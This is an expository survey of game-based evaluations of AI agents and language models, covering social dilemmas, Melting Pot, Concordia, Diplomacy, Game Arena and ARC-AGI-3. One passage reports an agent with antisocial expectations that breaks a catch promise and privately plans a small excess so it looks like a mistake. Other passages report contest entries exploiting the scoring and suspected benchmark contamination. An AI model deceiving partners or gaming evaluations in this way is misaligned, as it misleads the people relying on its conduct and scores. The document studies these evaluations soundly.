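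Akata and colleagues measured how well each model did by dividing its points by the most it could have earned if both players had acted entirely for its benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model earns that maximum by defecting every round against a player who always cooperates, so this measure favours selfish play.

GPT-4 played selfishly in this way. When its partner defected once and then cooperated for the rest of the match, GPT-4 never cooperated again. When told in advance that the partner would do this, it defected in every round, so it could use the pattern to its advantage. It cooperated again after the partner's defection only when the researchers mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

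In the battle of the sexes, GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a simple program that alternated between the two options. It did better when asked to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs of Claude 3.5 agents playing the same game came close to perfect coordination by the end of their matches, while Llama 3.1 405B agents stayed largely uncoordinated.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models and found similar play in competitive games but cooperation rates that varied 48-fold. Four frontier models from Anthropic cooperated 69.0 to 71.5 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated 1.5 to 6.3 per cent of the time. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its size or reasoning ability did. These rates describe a tendency more than a skill,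 since whether it is sensible to cooperate 70 per cent of the time depends on the partner.

How often a model cooperates can depend on details of the set-up. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99 per cent of prisoner's dilemma rounds when shown one past round, but in only 25 per cent when shown 80. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B almost always cooperated, however much history they were shown.

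In larger groups, the most robust model depends on the game. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested three models in three social dilemmas while raising the share of selfish players. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite held up best in a public goods game, where everyone shares the benefit of each contribution, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in a collective-risk game, where the group must raise enough money to avoid a likely loss. In a shared-resource game, Gemini's strategies worked in small groups but failed catastrophically in large ones. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) found that, in a collective-risk game with moderate or high risk, the model favoured by selection changed once the population was larger than one playing group.

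A single partner can change the result. *Social Priors* (2026) replaced one of five ordinary agents in a sustainable fishery with an agent trained to have antisocial expectations. The new agent caught 30 tons in the first month while the others caught 10 each, then promised to keep to 10. It privately planned to catch 12 in the second month, because so small an excess would look like a mistake. Cooperation broke down, even though the game and the other four agents had not been changed.

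### Melting Pot: trained agents among strangers

In most real dilemmas, people cooperate or defect through a long series of actions. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) uses the term "sequential social dilemmas" for games that work this way. Melting Pot, which DeepMind introduced in 2021, is the largest collection of these games for testing trained agents.

In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) build each test, called a scenario, from two parts. The substrate is the physical environment, including its map, objects and rules. The background population is a set of other players, usually trained in advance and then fixed. Researchers may train agents on the substrate as much as they like, but the agents meet the background players only in the test.

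This makes new tests easy to create, because putting new players on an existing map creates a different problem. The 2021 version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the second version, which has more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. Some are purely competitive or purely cooperative, but most have mixed motives.

The agents under test, called the focal population, may be in the majority (resident mode) or the minority (visitor mode). Leibo and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, whose maker can't know whether they will be rare or common on the road. The score is the average return of the focal agents only.

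Clean Up shows how much the background population matters. Seven players collect apples for one point each. The apples grow faster when a nearby river is clean, but pollution builds up steadily. Players have to leave the orchard to remove it, so each would rather pick apples while somebody else cleans.

| Background players | Agents under test | What works well |
|---|---|---|
| Four that spend much of their time cleaning, whatever the others do | Three | Only collect apples |
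| Three that only collect apples | Four | All clean at once, so that more apples grow than the free riders can eat |
| Four that alternate between 200 steps of cleaning and 200 of eating | Three | Clean while the others eat |
| One that cleans only if at least two others are cleaning | Six | Keep at least two agents cleaning |

An agent that learned to always clean would look cooperative, but it would waste its time in the first scenario. The map is the same in all four scenarios, so an agent has to work out what to do from the others' behaviour.

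Both versions of the study compared three learning methods, training each agent for a billion steps. They also trained "prosocial" agents that shared their rewards. Only the prosocial agents learned to play Clean Up significantly better than random, but they did worse than selfish agents on average across the whole collection. In the 2021 tests of the stag hunt and a version of the battle of the sexes, some prosocial agents matched their selfish counterparts in training but scored much closer to random with strangers. They had practised only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them.

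Of the three methods compared in both versions, the one that came last in 2021 came first in 2022, probably because the researchers had added a component that rescales rewards. Agapiou and colleagues warn against treating their results as a definitive ranking.

They also found problems with how they rescaled scores, which set random play at roughly 0 and an agent trained directly on the test scenario at 1. In a game called Coins, random play scored so badly that every method looked good by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way of the competent background players.

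### A contest won by written rules

In 2023, a public contest used four Melting Pot substrates, including Clean Up and a version of the prisoner's dilemma. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which had 51 scenarios they had not seen. Eight teams beat the best earlier result.

The winning team wrote separate rules for each substrate instead of training its agents. The rules included a way to tell the team's own agents from the background players, and the team refined them by watching the results. Many high-scoring teams left the background players badly off. In one recorded game, two agents from the same team removed the only background player and then divided the territory between themselves. This was good play under the contest's rules, because the score counted only the focal agents' rewards.

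Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, asked which abilities had earned the points. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social skills it seemed to require, such as reciprocity or following conventions. For each entry, Tešić and colleagues estimated an ability θⱼ for each skill j and a base chance ρ of doing well when a skill was not needed. They modelled the expected score in scenario i as the product

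Λᵢ = Πⱼ [ (1 − δᵢⱼ) ρ + δᵢⱼ θⱼ ]

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if scenario i requires skill j and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose there are only two skills. Agent A has a base chance of 0.9 and an ability of 0.4 in each skill, while agent B has 0.7 for everything. In a scenario that needs neither skill, A's expected score is 0.81 and B's is 0.49. In one that needs both, A's drops to 0.16 and B's stays at 0.49. If three-quarters of the scenarios need neither skill and the rest need both, A wins the contest by 0.65 to 0.49, despite being much worse at cooperating.

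The real results somewhat resembled this. Entries with high scores had higher base chances, and some entries with lower scores were better at reciprocity and following conventions. But some labels always appeared together, others applied to only a few scenarios, and Tešić and colleagues could use just seven of the original 16. The labels also explained little of the score for several entries. The analysis gives good reason to doubt that the contest ranked teams by cooperation, but it can't establish the correct ranking.

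### Concordia: dilemmas in words

The next contest, held in 2024, replaced maps with stories. In Concordia, an open-source simulator from Google DeepMind, agents describe in ordinary language what they want to do, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe the five substrates:

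- friends choosing a pub when they have different favourites
- merchants haggling over prices
- workers deciding whether to strike
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- contestants on a reality show playing small games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Twenty-five teams submitted agents. All had to use the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed only on the code around it. The average score was 0.426, on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five agents did clearly better than a simple baseline that the organisers called the "rational agent".

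The organisers recorded in advance which skills they expected each scenario to need. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main skill that separated the best agents from the baseline.

The final round put the five leading agents and the baseline together. The agent that had come first in the earlier round, with an Elo rating of 1588, finished last with 1433, behind the baseline. The agent that had come fourth, with 1564, won and finished 128 points above the former leader. The earlier gap between them was small, since a 24-point lead corresponds to a 53 per cent chance of winning. The final used different partners, so the reversal fits the pattern in the other social dilemmas.

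Several teams reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the 14 hidden ones, which suggests overfitting. Gemma 2 also sometimes produced irrelevant output. The contest is therefore useful for learning how to build such a test, but it provides little evidence of how well current language models cooperate.

### Diplomacy: alliances that nobody has to keep

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. A player usually needs another player's support to make much progress, but no promise is binding, and most alliances end in betrayal if the game lasts long enough.

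In 2022, Meta presented two programs for the board game Diplomacy. *AI Finds A Way* collects expert players' memories of both. One of them, Diplodocus, played a version without messages, in which players have to read each other's intentions from their moves. Zijlstra, who played Austria against it, recalled that it entered an Austrian home territory early on, which players would often take as an act of war. It later attacked again and finished in an extremely strong position.

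Cicero played the full game of Diplomacy, negotiating in English. Meta reported that over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game. This showed that a program could persuade people to form alliances when they were free to refuse.

Cicero's performance in Diplomacy is weaker evidence about cooperation in general. The players compete for a fixed number of territories, so two allies can both gain only at the expense of the other five. Cicero's score also counted only its own result, not its allies'. A program could do well at Diplomacy and still be a poor partner in Clean Up, where the whole group can gain.

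General-purpose language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had each model play 20 games as France, with three rounds of negotiation before each set of moves. Larger models generally did better, and 6 to 14 per cent of the models' orders were invalid. The two best models were OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2. o3 led by 3.1 points without negotiation (p = 0.021), but by only 0.65 points with it, which could easily be chance (p = 0.79). Whether the test clearly separates the two models therefore depends on whether they can negotiate, although 20 games are too few to show that they are equal when they can.

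Two newer games test negotiation in wars of conquest. In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), players see only the territories they control or border. People did about as well as the best language models. In *Age of LLM* (2026), two models fight each other. The models accepted only one of 14 proposals for peace and three of 46 for a ceasefire.

The scoring explains most of the peace figure, though it may look like a failure of diplomacy. Peace gives each side 1 point and a victory gives 3. If a defeat gives nothing, a side should refuse peace whenever its chance of winning is above one-third. When the war is certain to have a winner, at least one side has an even chance or better, and so has a reason to refuse. *Age of LLM* therefore treats most of the refusals as sensible.

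### Who decides what counts as cooperation?

Test designers choose both the scenarios and the scoring, so an agent may rank first because it fits their idea of cooperation. In chess, the rules define winning, so designers have little influence over which program counts as better. In Melting Pot, the designers decide how the unfamiliar players behave and whose rewards count. In Concordia, they also classify strategies as cooperative or non-cooperative in advance, and a language model assigns the points.

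Hidden scenarios stop teams from fitting their agents to particular partners, but not from exploiting the score itself, as the Melting Pot contest showed. Trivedi and colleagues also suspect that the hidden scenarios were too similar to the public ones. They suggest more varied scenarios, rankings for each substrate, and several measures of welfare. Leibo and colleagues had already proposed reporting the background players' average return and how equally they share it. In their tests, background players generally earned more with prosocial agents, which the main score didn't reflect.

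A more systematic approach is to vary the payoffs. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) recommends running the same mixed-motive environment under several reward settings. It argues that results from a single setting are incomplete because they don't show how agents would rank if they cared more or less about each other's rewards. Testing on all 144 two-by-two games also varies the payoffs and keeps designers from leaving out awkward cases, but these games are far simpler than one about sharing a river.

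Designers can also give up control of the partners, as in Concordia's final, where the contestants' agents made up most of the group. The result then depends on who enters, since a final with five ruthless agents could produce a different winner from one with five generous ones. It therefore helps to publish each agent's results with every type of partner alongside the overall ranking.

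## Game Arena: choosing ten games to compare language models

Game Arena is a public platform where language models play one another. As in Concordia's final, the winner depends partly on which other agents have entered. Google DeepMind launched the platform in August 2025 with Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. Google wanted an alternative to fixed sets of questions, because a model may remember the answers from its training data, and because the questions stop distinguishing models once they all score near the maximum.

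The first game was chess. Eight models played a knockout tournament for an online audience, but the leaderboard uses a much larger set of matches between every pair of models. According to *Game Arena*, a model receives the position and all the moves so far as text, with no list of legal moves. If it proposes an illegal move, it gets another try but no explanation of what was wrong. It loses the game on the fourth failure.

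### Werewolf and poker

In February 2026, Game Arena added Werewolf and two-player no-limit poker. Werewolf has eight players, two of whom are secretly werewolves. Each night, the werewolves choose a victim, a player called the Doctor protects someone, and another called the Seer learns one player's role. Each day, the survivors talk and vote to exile a suspect. The villagers win by exiling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half of the remaining players.

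The designers had to adjust the rules to make the game a fair contest. When Gemini 3 Pro played all eight roles in 500 trial games, the villagers won 73 per cent. The Seer could announce their role at once, and the Doctor could then protect them every night. The designers barred the Doctor from protecting the same player twice in a row, changed what happens after a tied vote and rotated the speaking order. After these changes, the villagers won 57 per cent of games.

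A poker match lasts 100 hands. Each model receives the full history of the match, including both players' cards from every finished hand, so it has a chance to learn its opponent's habits. Each pair of models played 20,000 hands, repeating every deal with the seats swapped.

The best model depended on the game. Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess and Werewolf but eighth of ten in poker, where it lost 15 big blinds per 100 hands. It folded 44 per cent of the time when the opponent opened with a raise, more often than any other model. GPT-5.2 came first in poker, winning 47 big blinds per 100 hands, but fourth in chess and third in Werewolf.

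Kelly presents Werewolf as a test of the soft skills that AI assistants need to work with people, but the results are better evidence of how models persuade and deceive other models. No people take part, and agents that cooperate well with one another can fail with human partners, as the Hanabi experiments showed.

### Ten games and six demands

By November 2026 the organisers had assembled a suite of ten games, excluding Werewolf. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 147,015 matches among 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

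Some of the games are less familiar than chess. In Lines of Action, players try to gather all their pieces into one connected group, and a piece moves as many squares as there are pieces on the line it moves along. In Dots and Boxes, players take turns joining dots, and whoever completes a box scores it and moves again. In Bargaining, two players divide books, hats and basketballs, and neither knows how much the other values each item. Word Association, inspired by the party game Codenames, is played in teams of two. One player gives a one-word clue to several words, and their teammate guesses them. Coin Game is also played in teams of two. Teammates collect coins on a grid without exchanging messages, and lose points for collecting the wrong colours.

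Plomecka and colleagues first listed properties that follow from each game's rules, such as whether players see everything. Fifteen volunteers, who were either game enthusiasts or AI researchers specialising in games, then rated how much each game demands of six abilities, from 0 (absent) to 5 (defining). None of them co-wrote the study. The table shows the average ratings.

| Game | Perfect information | Solved | Planning | Tactics | Spatial | Uncertainty | Social | Language |
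|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | yes | no | 4.9 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Checkers | yes | draw | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Four in a Row | yes | first player wins | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Dots and Boxes | yes | small boards only | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Lines of Action | yes | no | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Poker | no | no | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
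| Dark Hex | no | no | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Bargaining | no | no | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Word Association | no | – | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Coin Game | no | – | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

Every demand scores above 4 in at least one game, but the coverage is uneven. Half the games are two-player board games with almost the same profile, and language is central only to Word Association. No game has more than two sides. In both team games, a model's teammate is a copy of itself, so the suite doesn't test whether a model can cooperate with an unfamiliar partner.

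Bargaining is the only two-player game in which both sides can gain, but the combined leaderboard mostly doesn't reflect this because it records each match as a win, a draw or a loss. Two models that each earn 8 points from a deal get the same result as two that fail to agree and earn nothing. Plomecka and colleagues call for more games with hidden information, several parties and mixed motives. A leaderboard with more mixed-motive games would also need to count what the players earned together.

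The demand scores are rough. Raters skipped games they didn't know, so chess had 15 raters and Coin Game only three. Agreement between raters was 0.75 overall but only 0.34 for Dark Hex, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The raters also gave Lines of Action a 1 for uncertainty, although both players can see everything in that game, which should make its score 0. The scores are good enough to show that the suite has five similar board games, but not to support fine comparisons between Dark Hex and Coin Game.

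### Solved games that still separate language models

Two of the ten games are solved. Checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, and the first player can always win Four in a Row.

But the models don't play perfectly. In checkers, the best model is rated 1,375 Elo points above the worst, which implies that it would win more than 99.9 per cent of their games. In Four in a Row, the gap is 995 points. In poker, an unsolved game, it is only 439 points, partly because of the luck of the deal.

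Each pair of models plays Four in a Row in both orders, so the first player's advantage doesn't bias the comparison. If both models played perfectly, each would win once. The game will stop separating models once several of them reach that level, and so will checkers, which always ends in a draw between perfect players. Current models are still far from perfect play. They would reach it sooner if the rules let them run a solver during the match, so whether a solved game is informative depends on the tools allowed as well as on the model.

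### How one rating combines ten games

Chess games end in a win, a draw or a loss, while poker is scored in chips and Bargaining in points that depend on private values. To combine these results, Plomecka and colleagues reduce every match to a win, a draw or a loss, then fit a single Bradley–Terry rating, on the Elo scale, to all of them.

Each result from game g has the weight 1/N_g, where N_g is the number of results in that game, so every game has the same total influence. The models played 29,932 poker matches and only 8,838 chess games, so poker would have far more influence than chess without these weights. The weights make one chess result count about 3.4 times as much as one poker result.

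Converting results to wins discards the size of each victory, so a poker ranking by matches won can differ from one by chips won. In the earlier poker results, Grok 4 came third by chips won but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. GPT-5 mini lost far more chips than any other model, yet it won 65 per cent of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro.

On 11 November 2026, these were the five leaders. The last five columns give their places in individual games.

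| Model | Combined rating | Chess | Dots and Boxes | Bargaining | Coin Game | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 1 | 39 | 1 | 2 | not played |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | not played |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 15 | not played |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 | 9 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The top three have not played poker, because the poker data end on 8 October and cover only 28 of the models. A missing board game would matter less, since the suite has four others of the same kind. Earlier Gemini models' poker results are too mixed to predict how the new ones would do, since Gemini 3.7 Flash came fifth and Gemini 3.5 Flash came last.

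Poker is also the most expensive game. It accounts for a fifth of the matches but 72.5 per cent of the $1.44 million spent running the models. Each side calls its model about 258 times over the 100 hands, so a poker match costs about $35, compared with about 56 cents for a Bargaining match.

To save money, the scheduling software reduces the number of matches between two models in a game once it is fairly clear which is stronger. A pair gets its full quota of matches up to 95 per cent confidence. Above that the quota shrinks, so that a quota of 100 becomes 78 at 98 per cent confidence and zero at 100 per cent. This cut the number of matches across the whole suite by 62 per cent. Plomecka and colleagues checked the method on an older chess tournament in which every pair had played 40 games. Using about a quarter of the games, the method found the same top five in all 200 replays, compared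 with 54.5 per cent of replays when the same number of games was spread evenly among the pairs.

### Can one number summarise ten games?

The order of the models is fairly stable. Plomecka and colleagues tried six other ways of combining the results, such as averaging win rates or averaging each model's rank, and each one reversed the order of between 20 and 31 of the 741 pairs of models. Removing any one game left the top four unchanged. The combined rating is therefore a sound guide to roughly which models are strongest across these ten games.

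The combined rating is much less reliable as a forecast for any particular game. The average gap between two models is 92 points on the combined scale but 235 points within individual games. A 92-point lead corresponds to a 63 per cent chance of winning, and a 235-point lead to 79 per cent. So a typical game is more one-sided than you would expect from the combined ratings, and the favourite may well be the model with the lower combined rating.

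For example, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were effectively tied in the first release of the suite, which covered 23 models, with combined ratings of 247.0 and 243.3. But their direct matches were lopsided in most games.

| Game | Opus 5 wins | Draws | Sol wins | Which model used more reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 4 | 0 | 0 | Opus 5, 2.9 times as much |
| Four in a Row | 8 | 0 | 2 | Opus 5, 2.1 times |
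| Dots and Boxes | 28 | 0 | 8 | Opus 5, 2.8 times |
| Lines of Action | 14 | 1 | 3 | Opus 5, 1.7 times |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 8 | Opus 5, 1.1 times |
| Dark Hex | 25 | 0 | 15 | Opus 5, 3.0 times |
| Coin Game | 7 | 26 | 7 | Opus 5, 3.0 times |
| Poker | 82 | 0 | 118 | Sol, 2.2 times |
| Bargaining | 2 | 12 | 8 | Sol, 2.1 times |

Opus 5 won 54 matches and lost 13 across the four board games other than chess, while Sol won at poker and Bargaining. The Bargaining score alone is weak evidence that Sol is better at that game, because two equal players would produce a score at least that uneven in ten decisive matches about 11 per cent of the time. But Sol also ranked 12th in the whole field at Bargaining, while Opus 5 ranked 30th.

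Plomecka and colleagues explain the pattern with skill profiles. For each game, they measure how far a model's expected win rate is above or below 50 per cent, multiply this difference by the game's demand for a skill, and average over the games. For example, chess has a planning demand of 4.93 and poker 2.93. If a model wins 60 per cent of its chess games and 40 per cent of its poker matches, its planning score is (0.1 × 4.93 − 0.1 × 2.93)/2 = 0.10. Its uncertainty score, calculated the same way, is (0.1 × 0.47 − 0.1 × 4.93)/2 = −0.22. Opus 5's profile is stronger in planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, while Sol's is stronger in uncertainty, social reasoning and language.

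This description is useful, but it doesn't fit chess, where Sol won all eight games even though the raters gave chess nearly the same demands as the other board games. The results may also partly reflect when each model reasons at greater length, rather than what it can do. In the four board games that Opus 5 won, it wrote roughly two to three times as much reasoning per turn as Sol, while Sol wrote about twice as much as Opus 5 in poker and Bargaining. A fairer test of ability would give both models the same amount of reasoning in each game.

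Gemini 4 Carbon shows even more clearly that an average can hide a weakness. It scores at or near the top of the pool on all six skills but comes last of 39 in Dots and Boxes, a game that relies heavily on planning, tactics and spatial reasoning. It also used more text per turn there than any other model. Its rating alone doesn't show whether it chose bad moves or failed to return valid ones. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* models these two kinds of failure separately. It also derives the skills from the results of 57 models in 30 games rather than from experts' opinions of what the games require, although skills found this way don't come with names.

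The combined rating also depends on the schedule. Hamilton and colleagues proved that this can happen whenever results don't fit the Elo formula. It happened here when Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing each model and adding it again. The three leaders ended 61 to 71 points below their published ratings, a drop about as large as the gap between first and second place, mainly because they played fewer matches against much weaker opponents in the simulated schedule.

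### Near-copies and Nash averaging

Giving every game equal weight is fair only if each game adds something different. Suppose model A wins 60 per cent of its matches against model B in checkers and 35 per cent in poker. A's average is 47.5 per cent, so B leads. If the organisers add checkers on a slightly larger board and A again wins 60 per cent, its average rises to 51.7 per cent and it takes the lead, although neither model has changed.

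Redundancy is a real concern for Game Arena because five of its games are similar board games. Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their rating ignores redundancy. When they gave each category of games equal weight instead, 30 of the 741 pairs of models changed places and no model moved more than four places, so the effect on this suite seems modest. Games with similar descriptions can also produce different results. Opus 5 ranks sixth in checkers, Four in a Row and Lines of Action, but 26th in chess. Comparing models' results, as the information-gain method did for small video games, is therefore a safer way to find redundant games than comparing descriptions.

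Another approach is to keep every game and choose the weights so that copies don't affect the ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed this in 2018 and called it Nash averaging. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes it as a contest between two imaginary players, one who picks a model to make the score high and one who picks a game to make it low. The second player's equilibrium strategy gives the weight of each game, and a model's rating is its average score with those weights. If there are several equilibria, Nash averaging uses the most evenly spread one, as Nash clustering does.

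In the example, the equilibrium puts 60 per cent of the weight on checkers and 40 per cent on poker. Model A then scores 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 35 = 50 per cent, and so does B. The first player would always pick A if checkers had any more weight, and B if it had any less. If the second version of checkers is an exact copy, each version gets 30 per cent and the models remain tied. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes this as a way to include all available data without curating it.

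The method has drawbacks. Suppose A beats B in 90 per cent of checkers matches and 55 per cent of poker matches. The player who picks games tries to keep the best available score as low as possible, so it puts all the weight on poker and none on checkers, even though checkers separates the two models far better. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* objects that a few tasks may decide the whole evaluation even when plenty of data exist, and that organisers can no longer make an important task count more, because entering it twice has no effect. The guarantee also covers only exact copies of a game, and most redundant games are merely similar.

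Nash averaging was designed for two-player zero-sum contests. A later extension to more players and other payoffs lost the guarantee that adding copies doesn't change the ratings, and *Deviation Ratings* proposes a method that restores it.

Game Arena rates Werewolf differently, using a method based on *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Two imaginary players each pick a model, and a third picks a role. The third player gains when the two models' win rates in that role are far apart. If model A wins 60 per cent of its games as a werewolf and model B wins 40 per cent, but they win 58 and 57 per cent as villagers, the third player prefers the werewolf role. This avoids giving all the weight to a role in which the models hardly differ. The third player could also gain from picking a role in which the results differ only by chance, so the method gives less weight to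 roles with noisy results.

The resulting numbers are hard to interpret. Gemini 3 Pro led with a rating of 0.10 per cent, which is its average advantage in a mixture of match-ups that the calculation selects. On the 31,472 Werewolf games, an ordinary Elo rating and two voting methods put the eight models in the same order. The full results contained no cycles, though random samples of 1,000 games contained about two on average. Here, the elaborate rating changed how clearly the models were separated but not which came first.

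*Active Evaluation of General Agents* warns that copies of models can also distort Elo ratings. The 39 models in the suite include five versions of Claude Opus and five of Gemini Flash. If related models share a weakness, an opponent that exploits it gets credit several times.

### Remembered openings and famous games

Language models have probably been trained on much of what chess players have written about the game over the centuries. In the first chess results, the models kept playing the Sicilian Defence, one of the best-known replies to White's most common first move. To see whether the ranking depended on this opening, the organisers ran a second version that started from 20 common openings. The top two models swapped places, with only ten points between them in the new version, and the other nine kept the same order.

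This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on a single opening, but it is a weak test of memorisation. Each opening was only one move by each side, and the organisers chose the most popular ones on the chess site Lichess, so the models could still follow lines from their training data. Shuffling the starting positions of the pieces would be a stricter test.

A chess program's analysis showed that the models played about equally well in the opening and that the stronger ones pulled ahead in the middle of the game. Weak models also made most of their illegal moves late. In games with many errors, typically only 10 to 20 per cent of the retries came in the first half. *Game Arena* attributes this partly to memorised openings. Memorised moves therefore seem to make the start of a game less informative without deciding the result.

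Knowledge of chess can help in other ways, such as by teaching a model which positions are good. The raters scored chess and Lines of Action similarly, so models should do about as well in both if chess measured only general planning and spatial skill. But Gemini 3 Flash Preview ranks 12th in chess and 36th in Lines of Action, while Claude Opus 4.6 ranks 38th and 21st. Familiarity with chess may explain these differences. The way the software (the harness) presents each game could also contribute, since Opus 4.6's combined rating rose by 101 points after the harness changed.

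Familiar games are useful for testing because a model that loses is less likely to have misread the situation, so the result is a better measure of its strategy. The poker software, for example, describes each hand in the format of a popular poker site, which the organisers expect models to have seen often in training. The instructions also tell models to start from game-theoretic play and exploit an opponent's habits, which assumes they already know a lot about poker.

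A new game removes most of this prior knowledge. *Age of LLM* keeps the code of its war game private and generates a new random map for every match, so a model can't have memorised either. Models still know war games in general, and they receive the rules in writing. An unfamiliar game makes a loss harder to interpret, because the model may have planned badly or misunderstood the rules.

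## ARC-AGI-3: games whose rules the agent must discover

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, whereas players in *Age of LLM* know the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, launched it in March 2026, when the best language model scored 0.5 per cent. About six months later a newer model scored 99.9 per cent, but 62.7 per cent with different software around it.

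### What the player sees

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each turn, the player presses one of five keys, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move, and nothing changes until the player acts. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, but the player has to discover that. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

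The designers tried to make outside knowledge useless. The games rely only on basic ideas, such as objects, symmetry, gravity and that some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", and their public names are codes such as tr87. To rule out luck, the designers ran programs that chose moves at random for up to a million steps, and required that these programs beat no level after the tutorial.

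They also tested each game on about ten members of the public, and kept it only if at least two finished every level on their first attempt. When ARC Prize (2026) announced that humans score 100 per cent, it meant that every game had met this standard. A typical person does much worse. The results in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* for the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, add up to 145 completed games in 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

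### Scoring by actions

An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs as well as how far it gets. For each level, h is the human baseline, which is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, and a is the number the agent took. The level score is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 0.25 for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 0.01. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count. The cap of 1.15 stops a single shortcut from dominating the result. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the 1.15 as well, which would allow 1.32, but ARC Prize's documentation gives 1.15 as the most an agent can receive.)

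Later levels count for more. In this example, an agent finishes four levels of a five-level game.

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 4 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 60 | not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The agent earns 7.21 of a possible 15, or 48 per cent. Without finishing the fifth level, it could not have scored more than 10/15, or 66.7 per cent, however efficiently it played the first four. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

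The baseline is stricter than a median of all players because it leaves out those who got stuck. On a hard level, it is the median of the few people good enough to finish. Until April 2026, ARC Prize used an even stricter baseline, the second-best player. But in at least one level, a wrong early guess could put the minimum number of actions out of reach, so a lucky player could set a standard that skill alone would not meet.

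Squaring the ratio also makes low scores ambiguous in principle, since an agent could finish every level and still score 1 per cent by taking ten times as many actions as a human. But the official tests stop an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, when finishing would earn it 4 per cent for that level. The models that scored 0.5 per cent or less at launch left nearly all the levels unfinished.

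### Why new games were supposed to defeat memorisation

Chollet's first two ARC-AGI benchmarks used static puzzles. The solver saw a few pairs of coloured grids, inferred the rule that turned the first grid in each pair into the second, and applied it to a new grid. Each puzzle was different and the official test puzzles were secret, so a model could not answer from memory.

Because the secret puzzles still resembled the published ones, a developer could prepare for them by having a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this for millions of puzzles. The foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence includes a transcript in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think treated the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses those color codes, but the prompt mentioned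 neither the codes nor the benchmark.

ARC-AGI-3's designers keep most of its games hidden and made the hidden ones unlike the public ones. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for a competition on Kaggle. The designers checked for similarity by writing programs to solve the games. If one program could solve two games with half as much code as two separate programs, the games were probably too alike.

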